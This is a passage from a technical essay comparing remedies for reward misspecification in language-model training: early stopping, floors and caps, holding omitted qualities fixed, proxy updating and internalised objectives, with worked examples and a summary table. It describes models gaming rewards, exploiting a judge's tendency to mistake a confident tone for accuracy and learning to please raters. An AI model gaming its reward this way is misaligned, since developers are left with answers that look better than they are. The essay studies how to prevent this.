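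Even a stronger judge can miss neglected qualities if it grades against the same incomplete rubric. In Mahmoud's medical run, the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the original model when it didn't. A developer who relied on the first comparison would have kept training. To detect neglect, developers need to judge the whole answer or score the qualities at risk separately. Picking the best of 30 saved models is also a mild form of selection, so the chosen model needs a final test on new questions.

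Early stopping can only yield a model that training produces along the way. If none of these models is accurate enough, stopping sooner won't help. The KL penalty in Gao's experiment had the same limitation.

### Setting floors and caps

In constrained optimisation, the developer maximises the reward while requiring other scores to stay above set levels. If each quality q_i has a floor c_i, training maximises

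R + sum of μ_i(q_i − c_i).

The algorithm raises the penalty weight μ_i while q_i is below its floor and lowers it towards zero while q_i is above it. The developer therefore sets a minimum acceptable accuracy instead of a fixed exchange rate between accuracy and completeness.

In the first ibuprofen example, the squares of the four qualities could add up to at most 100, and rewarding only completeness eventually cut the sum of the qualities from a possible 20 to 10. With floors of 4 on accuracy, relevance and brevity, completeness can rise only to about 7.2 and the sum is 19.2, so even rough floors prevent most of the loss. But a developer can leave a quality out of the floors, just as they can leave it out of the rewards. If they forget to set a floor for brevity, brevity falls to zero and the sum is 16.2.

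Floors also require some measure of each protected quality. Once a floor begins to limit the reward, training can increase the reward by exploiting errors in that measure, such as a judge's tendency to mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

A cap instead gives no further credit for the rewarded quality above a set level. The upper thresholds in the British doctors' pay scheme were caps. Caps require no measure of the neglected quality, but someone has to know when more of the rewarded quality stops being worthwhile. In the same example, a cap of 5 on completeness gives the best sum, 20, if the remaining effort is divided evenly, but the cap gives the system no reason to divide it that way.

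### Holding omitted qualities fixed

For cases where the reward can't include every attribute, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a stricter constraint that requires the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. The proxy is the true objective with those attributes fixed at their starting values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility (Proposition 2).

In the model, holding the unrewarded attributes fixed prevents damage from neglect but can also block improvement. In the earlier exponential example, two attributes share a fixed resource and the system starts at (−1, 1). If the second attribute has to stay at 1, no resources are left to increase the first. U stays at −3.09, although trading some of the second attribute for the first could raise it to −2. Similarly, a rule against lengthening a two-line medical answer would prevent the assistant from adding the warning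 about kidneys.

The rule is also hard to enforce because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, the omitted attributes may be numerous and unknown. Researchers have tried to get around this by limiting a system's total effect on the world, much as a KL penalty limits the overall change in a model's answers.

### Updating the proxy

The second proposal is to let the person observe the results at regular intervals and then change the proxy or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, a wasteful system could do great harm between two checks. The best guarantee is therefore zero gain, which the person gets by switching the system off immediately (Proposition 3).

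Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that true utility has diminishing returns and that the system is efficient, meaning it never changes attributes more than the gain in its proxy score requires. They then prove (Theorem 3) that, close to the current state, the system will improve true utility if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, which are those where a small increase adds the most true utility per unit of resources.

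By Proposition 4, the person can repeat this step as long as the system doesn't move too far between checks. In the exponential example, suppose the system starts at (−1, 1). The first attribute has the higher sensitivity there, so the person rewards it. If the system moves half a unit between checks, it goes to (−0.5, 0.5) and then to the best state, (0, 0), where the person stops because the sensitivities are equal.

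If the system moves 0.8 units between checks, it is at (−0.2, 0.2) at the first check, where U is −2.04. U is still more sensitive to the first attribute, so the person continues. At the next check, the system is at (0.6, −0.6) and U has fallen to −2.37. Checking more often or training more slowly would avoid the overshoot.

The guarantee can also end before the system reaches the best state. Suppose the proxy can cover only one attribute, and the three attributes have sensitivities of 2, 2 and 1. Moving resources away from the third attribute would help, but Theorem 3 no longer applies because the two highest sensitivities are equal.

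Proposition 5 solves this by combining the two proposals. At each check, the person rewards the most and least sensitive attributes according to their true values, and the system holds everything else fixed. In a three-attribute version of the exponential example, a system starting at (−1, 0, 1) would trade the third attribute for the first until it reached (0, 0, 0), raising U from −4.09 to −3. Under all the assumptions of both proposals, repeating this process leads to the best state.

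These methods require less knowledge than writing a complete objective, because the person needs to know only what matters most at the moment. But someone still has to assess every attribute, including those outside the current proxy. Training a language model may also violate the efficiency assumption, since an update can make answers less accurate without making them more complete.

MetaRubric's changes in weight resemble this approach, but a high failure rate isn't the same as high sensitivity. A model may often fail a criterion because meeting it takes much effort, even if it adds little value. Yang and colleagues tested another kind of reweighting that emphasises the criteria on which a model's answers differ most. Its late medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 from ordinary training, so adjusting weights during training can also do harm.

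### Relying on the system's own regard for the objective

A fixed wage works only if employees will do careful work without a bonus. The corresponding quantity in Wang and Huang's model is 1 − λ, the degree to which the system has internalised the true objective. Unlike adding a criterion, internalising the objective can protect qualities that nobody thought to list.

Wang and Huang claim that better coverage and a lower λ are complements, so that each makes the other more valuable. They give an intuition for this but no proof, and the formula they state implies the opposite. It is

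∂²L/∂κ∂λ > 0,

where L is the loss of true value and κ is the share of dimensions that the reward leaves unmeasured. According to this formula, lowering λ saves more when more dimensions are unmeasured. Better coverage would therefore make internalisation less valuable, so the two remedies would be substitutes. Half of their intuition agrees with this, since they say internalisation matters most when coverage is poor. The other half, that coverage is especially valuable when λ is already low, contradicts the formula.

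In the four-quality example, the qualities behave mostly like substitutes. The table shows how far the true value falls below its maximum of 20 when every reward weight is 1.

| λ | One quality measured | Two measured | Three measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 4.88 | 3.36 | 1.65 |

Measuring a third quality reduces the loss by 1.71 when λ is 0.8 but only 0.44 when λ is 0.5. When λ is 0.2, measuring a second quality slightly increases the loss, because it gives that quality an advantage over the two that remain unmeasured. A developer may still want both remedies in case one fails, but shouldn't expect each to strengthen the other.

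Lowering λ is also difficult. Wang and Huang suggest training on human preferences, but a model trained this way may learn to please raters instead of adopting the developer's objective.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a criterion | Neglect of a known quality | Experiments on stated confidence and medical answers | Someone has to identify the quality and choose a sensible weight |
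| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | Best result in 13 of 15 training comparisons | Several model calls per question, and a judge that can miss faults |
| MetaRubric | Mainly mismeasurement, with some protection for relevance and concision | Better than ordinary training in 21 of 21 comparisons, with one run each | Extra judging and repeated revision |
| Opaque pay | Imbalance between measured tasks | Proofs for workers who dislike risk | Workers need compensation for uncertainty |
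| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that exploit a few criteria | Late gains of 2 to 7 points in science, with smaller and less reliable gains in medicine | No direct protection for unmentioned qualities |
| Early stopping | Overoptimisation from either neglect or mismeasurement | Peak scores in medicine about equal to those with dropout | Needs an independent score and can't raise the peak |
| Floors and caps | Neglect, if the limits cover the right qualities | Worked example | Needs suitable limits and, for floors, a measure of each protected quality |
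| Hold omitted qualities fixed | Neglect | Proof in a simplified model | Hard to enforce, and blocks useful trades |
| Update the proxy | Neglect that changes as training proceeds | Proof for an efficient system that changes slowly | Frequent assessment of every quality |
| Internalised objective | Neglect, including of qualities nobody listed | Simple model, with no proof that it reinforces better coverage | Hard to instil |
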